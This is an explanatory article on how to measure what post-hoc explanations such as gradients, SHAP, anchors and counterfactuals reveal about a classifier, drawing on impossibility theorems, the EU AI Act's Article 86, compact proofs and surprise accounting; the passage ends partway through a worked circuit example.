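# How to measure what an explanation reveals about a classifier's reasoning

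## What makes an explanation of a classifier informative

A classifier is a trained model that maps each input to one of a fixed set of labels. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", and a hospital might use one to sort chest scans into "clear" and "suspicious". Many classifiers are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision off their parameters. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations, meaning any statement, score, example or diagram offered as an account of why a model gave an output or how it works. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act establishes a right to an explanation. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue that to meet such a right, an explanation has to be based on the model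 and the particular case, so a developer cannot make one up. Ideally, somebody could also verify or contest it.

The informativeness of a true explanation is how much it adds to what the reader already knows about the classifier, which may be nothing.

### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. The simplest version is the gradient, which lists the rate at which the output changes with a small change in each feature. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For every combination of the other features, it compares the model's average output when a feature is known with the average when that feature is unknown, then adds up the weighted differences. The scores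 add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that only these scores satisfy three axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a fixed definition of "unknown". One can average over the unknown feature's values among inputs that share the known features, or over its values in the whole population. These two methods can give different scores for the same decision.

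An anchor is a simple rule that the input satisfies, such as "income above 30,000 and debt below 5,000", together with its precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as the original input. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that gets a different label. Günther and colleagues distinguish the smallest change that flips the label from what practical algorithms return, which can be any input with a different label. If the change is the smallest, a reader can infer that every input closer to the original keeps the original label, but the usual counterfactual doesn't support this inference.

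In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) studies highlighted words, free-text rationales and chain-of-thought reasoning (the steps a language model writes before its answer) for language tasks. Concept explanations score ideas that people recognise, such as stripes in a picture, instead of raw pixels. Other explanations describe an internal mechanism, which is a specified computation, such as one in a group of neurons, that supposedly produces part of the model's behaviour. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) count summaries of such internal activity as explanations, along with scores and examples.

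### Faithful, plausible, and still empty

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. A text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce convincing sentences about a classifier's decisions, but nothing in the training ties those sentences to the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

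They also doubt that an explanation can be completely faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it leaves out some detail, and on some inputs it will misdescribe what the model did. They propose grading faithfulness by degree instead of judging it as yes or no.

A faithful explanation may contain nothing new. Günther and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the explanation is just the output, such as "the model refused you because it returned 'refuse'". This is perfectly faithful but useless to anyone who has already seen the decision. A method that always highlights the largest number in the input is also useless, because it gives the same result for every classifier and so cannot help anyone tell them apart.

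Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses "informativeness" more loosely, as one of the aims that lead people to want interpretable models. Engineers train a classifier to reduce error, but its practical purpose is often to inform a person's decision. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student asking her adviser where to send a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student can't combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. On Lipton's account, an explanation can be informative without showing how the model works, as when a diagnostic model points to similar past cases.

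Those past cases may inform the doctor about the patient but hardly at all about the model, and a measure has to distinguish these two kinds of information. A theorem by Guo and colleagues illustrates the difference. When a physician must decide on a biopsy using a scan and a model's risk score, an explanation computed from those two adds nothing to what an ideal reasoner who has both can work out about the disease. It may still help a real physician, who overlooks things. However, the theorem takes the classifier as fixed and concerns only what can be learned about the disease. Someone who is unsure how the classifier works can learn about it from the same explanation, and informativeness here refers to that kind of learning.

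### A lender with sixteen possible rules

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's income, debt, age and postcode. Each of these features has a pass mark (for postcode, a list of accepted areas), and the lender approves anyone who passes on every feature in a hidden subset of the four. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible subsets, and so 16 possible rules, ranging from approving everyone to requiring all four passes. An applicant knows the pass marks but not the subset, and considers the 16 rules equally likely. She passes on all four features and the lender approves her. All 16 rules would have approved her, so the decision alone doesn't rule out any of them.

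The lender now adds an explanation. We can measure how much information she gains from it using a method proposed by the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap and described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005). A statement with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Here p is the share of the 16 rules under which the statement would be true, so each bit halves the list of possible rules.

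| Statement to the approved applicant | Rules left | Bits | True if the rule is income and debt? | True if postcode counts as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You met our criteria" | 16 | 0 | yes | yes |
| "With a lower income we would have refused you" | 8 | 1 | yes | yes |
| "Income and debt count" | 4 | 2 | yes | yes |
| "Only income and debt count" | 1 | 4 | yes | no |

The counterfactual about income falling below the pass mark holds under exactly the 8 rules that include income. The last statement rules out all but one rule.

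The lender's model is the same in every row, so the bits cannot be a property of the model. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021) makes a similar distinction between explanation methods, explanations and interpretability, and treats only interpretability as a property of the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) instead argues that people should use models simple enough to provide their own explanations, which are then faithful to what the model computes. The distinction would then matter less. This view has some merit, because applicants would have nothing to guess if the lender published its rule.

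A model's simplicity alone, however, does not make its explanations informative. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other, and Lipton notes that a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a simple model can get an empty explanation. Günther and colleagues use the gradient to explain a decision tree only three levels deep. The tree's output is flat except at the steps between regions, so the gradient is zero at almost every input, and the reader learns only that the input is not exactly on a step. A complicated network can get both an uninformative explanation and a quite informative one for the same decision.

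### What the reader knew, and what the reader asked

The bit counts in the table are for one reader, and they can differ for readers who already know different things. Suppose the lender refuses another applicant, who fails only on postcode. The refusal gives him 1 bit, because 8 of the 16 possible rules include postcode. If the lender then adds "from an accepted postcode we would have approved you", he learns nothing more, because that is true under all 8 remaining rules. A lawyer who already knows that the lender ignores age and postcode starts with 4 possible rules, so "only income and debt count" gives her 2 bits, compared with 4 for the first applicant.

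How informative an explanation is depends on what the person already knows, as philosophers recognised well before anyone was explaining neural networks. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl borrow the example of a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows his job but not the medicine needs to hear how asbestos fibres cause cancer, while someone who knows only the medicine needs to hear about his job. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) later calls an explanation trivial if the person already knew it.

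Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, turn the idea into a calculation much like the lender's. Bob asks Alice why she is tanned. He knows that a tan requires either a stay in Rome while it is sunny or some other cause, such as a tanning salon. Five combinations of these circumstances are consistent with her tan. Her answer, "Because I was in Rome," leaves two of them and lets him infer that Rome was sunny. If he had already known that it rained there all week, the same answer would have explained much less.

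Experiments on explanations should record what readers knew at the start, and *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) recommends that researchers either control or measure people's prior intuitions. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) scores an explanation by the information it shares with the prediction, given a summary of the user's background. Because the score concerns the prediction, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the user has learned the rule behind it. Readers must also be able to absorb what is new. *ELI-Why* (2025), a study of answers to everyday why-questions, counts an explanation as informative for a person only if it introduces unfamiliar concepts that connect with what the person already understands.

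An explanation's usefulness also depends on the question being asked, which bits do not measure. "With a lower income we would have refused you" and "postcode does not count" both cut 16 rules to 8. But only the second answers an inspector who wants to know whether the lender discriminates by neighbourhood. After the first, the chance that postcode counts is still one half. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis notes that people often use a contrast to signal the information they want, as in "Why did he visit Melbourne rather than Oxford?" A reason that would have fitted either trip, such as a liking for good company, does not answer that question. Harding and colleagues go further and grade an explanation entirely by how much better the listener does at some task after hearing it than when acting on prior beliefs. This grade, which can be negative, is a sensible way to compare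 explanations once somebody has fixed the task, but it gives no single figure for readers whose tasks differ.

### Why truth needs its own test

Now suppose the hidden rule uses income, debt and postcode. The statement "Only income and debt count" is now false, but it still scores 4 bits because it picks out one rule in 16. The applicant who believes it eliminates 15 rules, including the true one. If she moves to an area off the lender's list and applies again, she will expect an approval and get a refusal. The error comes entirely from the word "only", which adds 2 of the 4 bits. Without that word, the statement is true and worth 2 bits.

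Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this consequence. On their measure, a false sentence can be highly informative, and a self-contradiction carries infinitely many bits. The philosopher Luciano Floridi replied that only true content should count as information. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why each answer seems incomplete. If exactly 200 people will attend an event, the caterer is far better off being told falsely to expect 201 than being told truly to expect between 100 and 200. A false explanation may likewise be close to the truth. The lender's false statement is right about three of the four features, but it is of little help to the inspector, who cares about the fourth.

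It is better to judge an explanation's truth and its strength separately, as Lewis does. His list of the ways an explanation can disappoint has separate entries for misinformation, true information that excludes too few possibilities, "stale news" and answers to the wrong question. He doubts that anyone should try to define a single virtue that combines closeness to the truth with strength. An explanation of a classifier should therefore be tested both for whether it is true of the model and for how many possibilities it excludes. A good result on the second test matters only if the explanation passes the first.

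### When nobody knows the true reasoning

Somebody can check an explanation of the lender's decision by looking up the rule. A bank that runs a neural network can have all of the network's parameters and still have no rule to look up. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations for accuracy does not help, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers also cannot use human notes on which evidence *should* have decided a case, because such notes record how a sensible person would reason, and a classifier may reason differently, especially when it is wrong.

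Past decisions are not enough to identify the rule a classifier uses. Suppose everyone in a lender's files from a rejected postcode also fails on debt. Then a rule that rejects applicants for debt alone and a rule that rejects them for either debt or postcode agree on every applicant in those files, so the files cannot show which rule the classifier uses.

Researchers have filled the gap with assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the tests in use when they wrote. Even a one-line rule can violate all three. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, but the two debt rules reason differently and still make the same predictions for the applicants on file. The second is that, on similar inputs, similar reasoning goes with similar decisions, but the same rule gives opposite answers to two applicants whose incomes are a pound apart,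 on either side of the threshold. The third is that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest, but under "income and debt" passing on income makes no difference to someone who fails on debt.

Every measure of informativeness needs a substitute for the classifier's true reasoning, and the quality of that substitute limits how much the score can reveal about the classifier. The substitute might be how the model responds when an experimenter alters the input, how well a reader predicts the model's outputs (its simulatability), or a rule that researchers planted in the model.

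## Theorems on when an explanation narrows down the possible classifiers

The loan applicant could count how many of her 16 rules were still possible after an explanation. With a neural network, there are infinitely many candidates, and infinitely many can remain even after an explanation rules out infinitely many. Günther and colleagues therefore replace the count with a measure of how flexible the remaining candidates are. Using it requires only a description of the possible classifiers and a way to tell which of them would give the same explanation, so the reader doesn't have to know the classifier's true reasoning.

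These theorems started from a conjecture that a classifier can have useful explanations for all its individual decisions only if it is already simple. They apply to explanations of single decisions, computed after training, where each input is a row of numbers.

### Three nested sets of classifiers

In this framework, a classifier computes a score f(x) for each input x, and the sign of the score gives the label. The reader starts with the class F of all functions that f might be, given what the reader knows. F might be all decision trees with at most three levels, or all differentiable functions (roughly, those whose graphs have no jumps or corners).

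The reader then sees the score for one input, x₀, and afterwards an explanation of it. Each step shrinks the class:

prediction set = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

explanation set = {g in the prediction set : the explanation given for f at x₀ also holds for g}

An explanation is *non-trivial* if it removes at least one function from the prediction set. This is a weak requirement that even the gradient of a shallow decision tree meets. An explanation is *informative* if the explanation set has a strictly lower Rademacher complexity than the prediction set.

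Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Draw n inputs from the population and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the function in the class whose scores agree best with those labels, where agreement means the average of label times score. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over all draws and tosses:

Rₙ(F) = E [ sup over f in F of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

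Here the xᵢ are the inputs, the σᵢ are the random labels, and "sup" means the largest value that functions in F can reach or approach.

Suppose F contains two classifiers, "approve everyone" (always +1) and "refuse everyone" (always −1), and n is 2. Half the time, both coins land the same way and one of the classifiers has an agreement of 1. Otherwise, both have an agreement of 0. The complexity is the average of these, 1/2. Once the reader sees a single approval, only "approve everyone" remains. The complexity then falls to 0, because a single fixed classifier has an average agreement of 0 with random labels.

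If scores lie between −1 and 1, the highest possible complexity is 1, and a class reaches it when it can fit any labels on any sample. By contrast, *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) notes that the complexity of linear models with bounded weights shrinks like 1/√n as the sample size n grows. Gradients are most informative for linear models, because the gradient and one score determine the entire function and leave only that function in the explanation set.

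### Why a gradient reveals so little about a flexible classifier

A reader may know only that the classifier is differentiable, with scores between −1 and 1. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is then not informative for any such classifier, however large n is. They prove this by constructing a function that has the same explanation as the classifier but behaves differently elsewhere.

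A function g in the prediction set may have the wrong gradient at x₀, in which case the explanation rules it out. But with probability 1, none of the n sampled inputs is exactly x₀, so some ball around x₀ contains none of them. We can replace g with the true classifier f inside a ball half as wide, leave g unchanged outside the larger ball, and join the two smoothly in between. The new function has f's score and gradient at x₀, so it belongs to the explanation set. It also has g's score at every sampled input. The explanation set can therefore fit any sample as well as the prediction set can, so the two complexities are equal.

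An applicant's score could therefore rise with income at exactly her income but start falling a penny above it. The same construction works for "noisy linear" functions, which stay within a small distance of a linear function but may wiggle steeply. The gradient of such a function can depend entirely on the wiggles rather than on the overall trend.

SHAP averages the model's output over the population, but the SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the overall average output and on the scores of inputs that match x₀ exactly on at least one feature. If features vary continuously, a random sample almost surely contains no such match. A deep enough tree can put each sampled input in its own tiny region and give it any label, without changing the SHAP values at x₀. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is therefore not informative for trees of unlimited depth. This holds even for sums of one-feature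 trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. The theorem assumes that exact matches have probability zero, which is reasonable for income but not for the number of children. Günther and colleagues expect many of their results to hold under weaker assumptions.

Anchors fail on deep trees for a similar reason. If an anchor has 95% precision, the reader doesn't know which inputs are the exceptions to its rule, and a deep tree can have them wherever they are needed to fit a finite sample. An ordinary counterfactual only adds one more labelled input, which a flexible class can also fit.

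### Conditions that make explanations informative

Each of these explanations becomes informative if the reader has stronger knowledge of the classifier, as Günther and colleagues also prove.

| Explanation | Not informative if the reader knows only that the classifier is | Informative if the reader also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a differentiable function, or a polynomial of any degree | limits on the gradient's size and on how fast it changes |
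| Ordinary counterfactual | a differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | a Lipschitz limit and the counterfactual's score, or a maximum tree depth |
| SHAP values | a tree of any depth | a maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | a maximum depth |

A limit on how fast the gradient changes (a curvature limit) makes the slope at x₀ a guide to a neighbourhood of known size. Without it, the slope could reverse immediately, even if the gradient's size is limited. A Lipschitz limit caps how much the score can change per unit of distance, so inputs close enough to a counterfactual must share its label. A tree with at most K levels of splits has at most 2ᴷ final regions, and fitting the counterfactual uses up one of them. Losing that region has a detectable effect once the sample has at least 2ᴷ − 1 inputs, which is 7 for K = 3 but more than a million for K =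 20.

Anchors with perfect precision and counterfactuals guaranteed to be the closest are informative even for trees of unlimited depth. This is because both fix the label throughout a region, and a random sample can land in that region.

Developers can use the same idea to make other explanations informative. For example, they can report a gradient together with a radius and a limit on how much the gradient varies within that radius. Günther and colleagues prove that this combination is informative for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients, although the gradient alone is not.

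Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) extend this to counterfactuals and SHAP in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They imagine a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and told to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reapplies, and the counterfactual doesn't rule out a refusal at 34, or with $15,000. An explanation card would add the range over which the advice holds. On their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice is to save 100 Deutschmarks. It holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and the card includes a warning that a change of job may alter the result.

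A counterfactual becomes informative if the developer certifies a region around it in which every input gets the favourable label. SHAP values become informative if they vary little enough across a neighbourhood. Even then, a reader can draw the wrong conclusion. In one heart disease example, the SHAP values for age are higher for older patients, but one patient's predicted risk falls when only his age increases. Changing his age also changes the SHAP values of his other features, which a plot for age alone does not show.

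A certificate also has to be true, and a developer with full access to the model is much better placed to establish a region of stability than the people who must rely on the certificate. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies outsiders who pool the decisions and explanations they receive and check them for consistency. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes.

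### When attributions do no better than guessing

Günther and colleagues ask whether a reader has learned anything at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether the reader can answer a particular question, such as whether a higher income would raise this applicant's score. Their theorems cover attribution methods with two properties:

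- *Completeness*: the attributions add up as SHAP's do, to the model's output minus its average over a baseline (the population or a single reference input).
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP is linear too, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, has both properties.

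The theorems assume that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. They also assume that, whatever the model does inside the neighbourhood, the class of possible models includes every way of continuing it outside with two linear pieces. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this last assumption, but linear models do not, and for them the attributions give correct answers.

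Under these assumptions, any attribution value is compatible with any local behaviour. If income is the only feature, completeness forces its attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose two models both give her a score of 0.6 and average 0.4 across the population. Income then gets an attribution of +0.2 in both, even if the score rises with income near her in one model and falls in the other. A flexible model can always keep its average at 0.4 by adjusting scores far from her. With more features, linearity allows the same construction using income alone.

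"No better than random guessing" has an exact meaning here. Suppose the user looks at the attribution and answers "rises" or "falls", perhaps with the help of a coin. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all the models whose score rises, and sensitivity is the lowest among all those whose score falls. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "falls" 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. That reaches this limit, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. But the theorem only covers guarantees that hold for every model in the class. Reading the attribution could still give the right answer for most of the models that people train.

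Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at less extreme cases. For a family of simple curves with a random coefficient, they proved that the attribution's sign differs from that of the curve's slope between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. To find how a network's output actually depended on a feature, they moved that feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

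The gradient's advantage makes sense because the gradient does not depend on how the model behaves far from the input. It correctly indicates whether a small enough change in a feature will affect the output. The more sharply the model curves, the smaller that change must be, and Günther and colleagues want developers to disclose this curvature.

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) argues that Shapley values and LIME cannot reliably detect locally important features, even when they are computed exactly and the features are independent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. If one model relies more on the first of two features and an equally good model relies more on the second, a single ranking that orders every pair must be wrong about one of the models. None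 of these results addresses the difficulty of computing an explanation, but *The Query Channel* (2026) shows that methods that mask features may fail to recover a simple explanation even when a valid one exists.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. If its output has a Lipschitz limit, meaning a limit on how fast it can change, then a feature that affects the output must do so over a range of values, and enough random trials will find the effect. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether changing any of ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 evaluations detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Direct testing has an advantage here over SHAP and Integrated Gradients, because the impossibility theorem applies to them even when the model has a Lipschitz limit. However, the number of evaluations needed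 grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

### How much depends on the class of functions

The negative theorems cover classes of classifiers so large that hardly anything could be informative about them. An ordinary counterfactual is just one labelled input, and the proof that it is uninformative works equally well for a million labelled inputs. By this standard, someone who watched a lender decide a million applications would learn nothing about its classifier if that classifier could be any differentiable function. People do learn from such records because they expect similar applicants to get similar decisions, which amounts to choosing a smaller class. The theorems show that an explanation needs an assumption of this kind to be informative, but they don't show that the assumption is usually false.

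Günther and colleagues add that if each of several explanations is uninformative, so is the whole collection. This holds for gradients of differentiable functions, since one can adjust a function locally around each explained input, but the definition does not guarantee it in general. Two sets of candidates can each be as flexible as the original set while their overlap is much less flexible.

The theorems also put the boundary between informative and uninformative explanations in an odd place. On a bounded range of inputs, every polynomial has some limit on its slope and curvature. Yet according to the theorems, a reader who knows only that the classifier is a polynomial learns nothing from its gradient, while one who knows specific limits learns something, even if those limits are so large that the gradient is informative only in a microscopic neighbourhood. The paper acknowledges that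 its definition gives a yes or no when practitioners need to know how much an explanation reveals, and it leaves open which limits are tight enough to be useful. A later paper by the same authors likewise concedes that a counterfactual can count as stable when its region is too small to be useful, which is why the card states the region's size.

The positive theorem about SHAP on shallow trees shows that an explanation can be "informative" in a very weak sense. Its proof uses only the fact that the SHAP values and the score together reveal the model's average output, which rules out trees with a different average. If the lender published only that average, it would be informative by the same argument, but the applicant would learn nothing from it about which features counted.

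An explanation can also answer an auditor's question without reducing the complexity. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's classifier ever uses age, and receives a counterfactual in which only the applicant's age has changed. The label is different, so the classifier uses age. Every function in the explanation set also uses age, yet the set can fit random labels as well as before. The explanation is therefore useful to this auditor without being informative, although Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as a necessary condition for a useful explanation.

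They anticipate a related objection, that a local explanation is only supposed to account for one decision. They reply that nobody can judge explanations in isolation, and that explanation algorithms themselves probe the model at other inputs. This is a good reply when the inspector wants to know how often age matters, or how the lender would treat the next applicant. One counterfactual cannot answer either question without some assumption about the model. A zero gradient for age cannot clear the lender either, since age may matter at nearby inputs. The theorems are best read as limits on generalising from one explanation, and they are convincing when read that way.

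Rademacher complexity also ignores how likely each function is, so a few functions can keep it high even if a reader has good reason to think that nobody would train them. Günther and colleagues (2026) respond that a bank may be unlikely to use such a function, but applicants can't take this for granted. Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues give some support to both views. They found that gradients carried usable information about some ordinary networks trained on tables, but they found no way to know in advance which method would work for a given task.

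### The argument about Article 86

*Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. Günther and colleagues "find it hard to imagine" that current methods for explaining single decisions could be appropriate under this law, unless the developer adds information about the model.

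*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argued against these methods on legal, philosophical and technical grounds, for situations where the two sides have opposing interests. The new argument applies even if the provider is honest. It combines the theorems with the premise that a meaningful explanation must let its recipient deduce something definite about the classifier. According to this argument, the recipient can't do so if the classifier might be any deep tree or any differentiable function.

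The premise is a reading of the law, and the article doesn't define "meaningful". A counterfactual that changes only the account balance identifies a factor that affected the decision, and a court might accept that factor as a main element of it. The argument is stronger if the purpose of the right is to let people contest decisions, as the consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). To argue that a refusal was unfair or mistaken, an applicant will often need to know how the lender treats people like her, which she can't infer from a single counterfactual.

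Article 86 places the duty on the deployer, such as the bank. The deployer may have bought its classifier and be unable to certify anything about it. Günther and colleagues suggest that explanation cards could help, because Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers the information they need to interpret its output. That requirement applies to the listed systems from 2 December 2027.

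## Scoring one explanation without a rival to compare it with

Suppose an inspector has one explanation of a lender's classifier and wants to know how good it is. A yes-or-no verdict is of limited use to her, but she has no second explanation to compare it with, and nobody can tell her how the classifier really reasons. Researchers have found ways to give the explanation a numerical score by turning it into a proof, measuring how surprising the classifier's behaviour still is given the explanation, or training an adversary to attack the evidence for each decision.

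### What "no baseline" can mean

Someone who complains of having no baseline may lack any of these:

- *A rival*: another explanation of the same classifier.
- *The true reasoning*: a correct answer against which to mark the explanation.
- *A reference point*: the condition that counts as zero or as full marks on the score.

An explanation can be scored without comparing it with another, as with the bit counts for the lender's statements. A comparison can even mislead, since the better of two poor explanations still scores higher.

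We can also score an explanation without knowing the classifier's true reasoning, as long as the explanation has consequences we can check. For example, if only income and debt count, changing an applicant's postcode will never change the decision, and anyone who can run the classifier can test this. Failing the test refutes the explanation, but passing it is weaker evidence because different rules can give the same decisions.

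Scoring a single explanation is much harder without a reference point. Suppose a lender approves 95% of applicants, and a reader who has studied an explanation predicts 95% of the decisions correctly. Someone who knows only the approval rate can do equally well by always answering "approve". The reader's score is impressive if zero means no correct predictions, but it shows no gain if zero means the accuracy of the best constant guess. Three common scores also depend on the choice of zero: normalized simulatability gain, fraction of variance explained and share of loss recovered.

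The methods below also score an explanation against a reference point, but they take that point from the classifier and its task, so the inspector doesn't need a second explanation. She does need to know which reference point scores zero and whether that choice is sensible.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Anyone who understands how a classifier works should be able to prove something about its accuracy without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a score in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation of how a model works to write a proof that the model's accuracy is at least some number b, then measure the proof's length and tightness. The length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to calculate b from the model's weights, and the tightness is b divided by the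 true accuracy.

The method uses two proofs as reference points, both available for any classifier with a finite number of inputs. The null proof establishes that the accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work. The brute-force proof runs the model on every input to get the exact accuracy, which takes a lot of work but doesn't require understanding the model. A good explanation yields a proof far shorter than brute force and a bound well above zero.

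Gross and colleagues tried this on very small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Each had one layer and one attention head, the component that determines which parts of the input the model draws on. The input was a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output was the largest of them, so these models are classifiers with 64 labels. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, and brute force was not feasible for lists longer than four. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

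The weights of one model show that it attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Adding one to a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Everything else in the model has little effect. Summary statistics confirmed the same pattern in all 151 models.

The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies that use more or less of this explanation. One uses the fact that attention, copying and a direct path from the last number to the output are separate parts of the model. In such a network, correct answers on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, guarantee a correct answer on the full list. Shorter proofs check only pairs of numbers. Some also treat attention as depending only on a number's size, then allow for the largest error this could cause.

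| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check the simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Check pairs, with simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 2²² | 28.4% | 2¹² |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 models. Checking the simpler lists takes about 34 million operations instead of 140 trillion, and lowers the proved accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

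The last column shows the *unexplained dimensionality*, the number of free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs a score for each of the 64 labels on each of the 64⁴ lists, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers. Checking the simpler lists leaves about 16,000. This count is the study's closest measure of what a reader still has to learn about the model, but it is calculated as if the explanation were true, and only the bound tests whether it is.

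The bound tests the explanation because each proof assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. The general part of the proof holds for any model with this architecture, so a wrong explanation cannot produce a false bound. A proof built on the idea that these models attend to *smaller* numbers would still be valid, but its bound would be useless. Unlike the bit counts for the lender's statements, a compact proof therefore tests both an explanation's truth and its strength.

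Across all the strategies, shorter proofs gave looser bounds. Within a single strategy, models that fitted the explanation more closely got tighter bounds. Gross and colleagues measured the fit by how strongly one pattern, the size of the number, dominated attention. In the strategy with the clearest trend, differences in fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness. When they pooled the strategies, more understanding instead went with looser bounds, because a more compressed account of the model loses more detail. A bound is therefore a sign of a poor explanation only if it is loose compared with bounds from proofs of similar length.

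The method also gives the inspector no way to weigh length against tightness, so she can't use it to decide whether 95% from 34 million operations is better than 70% from 2 million. Sometimes she won't need to, because one explanation is better on both counts. For example, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) explains networks that learned to combine rearrangements of four or five objects, and its explanation gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations do.

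### Counting the surprise that is left

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that supported the work on compact proofs, proposed a single scale in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). The method starts from something a model does and asks how surprising it is to someone who has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

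The surprise of the explanation is the number of times something in it "just worked out", or equivalently the number of free choices it makes. The surprise of the behaviour is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the explanation gives to the behaviour. These correspond to a proof's length and its looseness, but both are in bits, so we can add them, and a lower total is better.

ARC's worked example is a circuit that takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE or FALSE. The top half passes the inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The bottom half does the same with the same inputs, and a last gate combines the two results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs.

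| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, so 256 outputs that are all TRUE carry 256 bits of surprise.

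It takes 1 bit to say that the last gate is an OR, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs, so each output is then TRUE with probability 0.75. That leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits.

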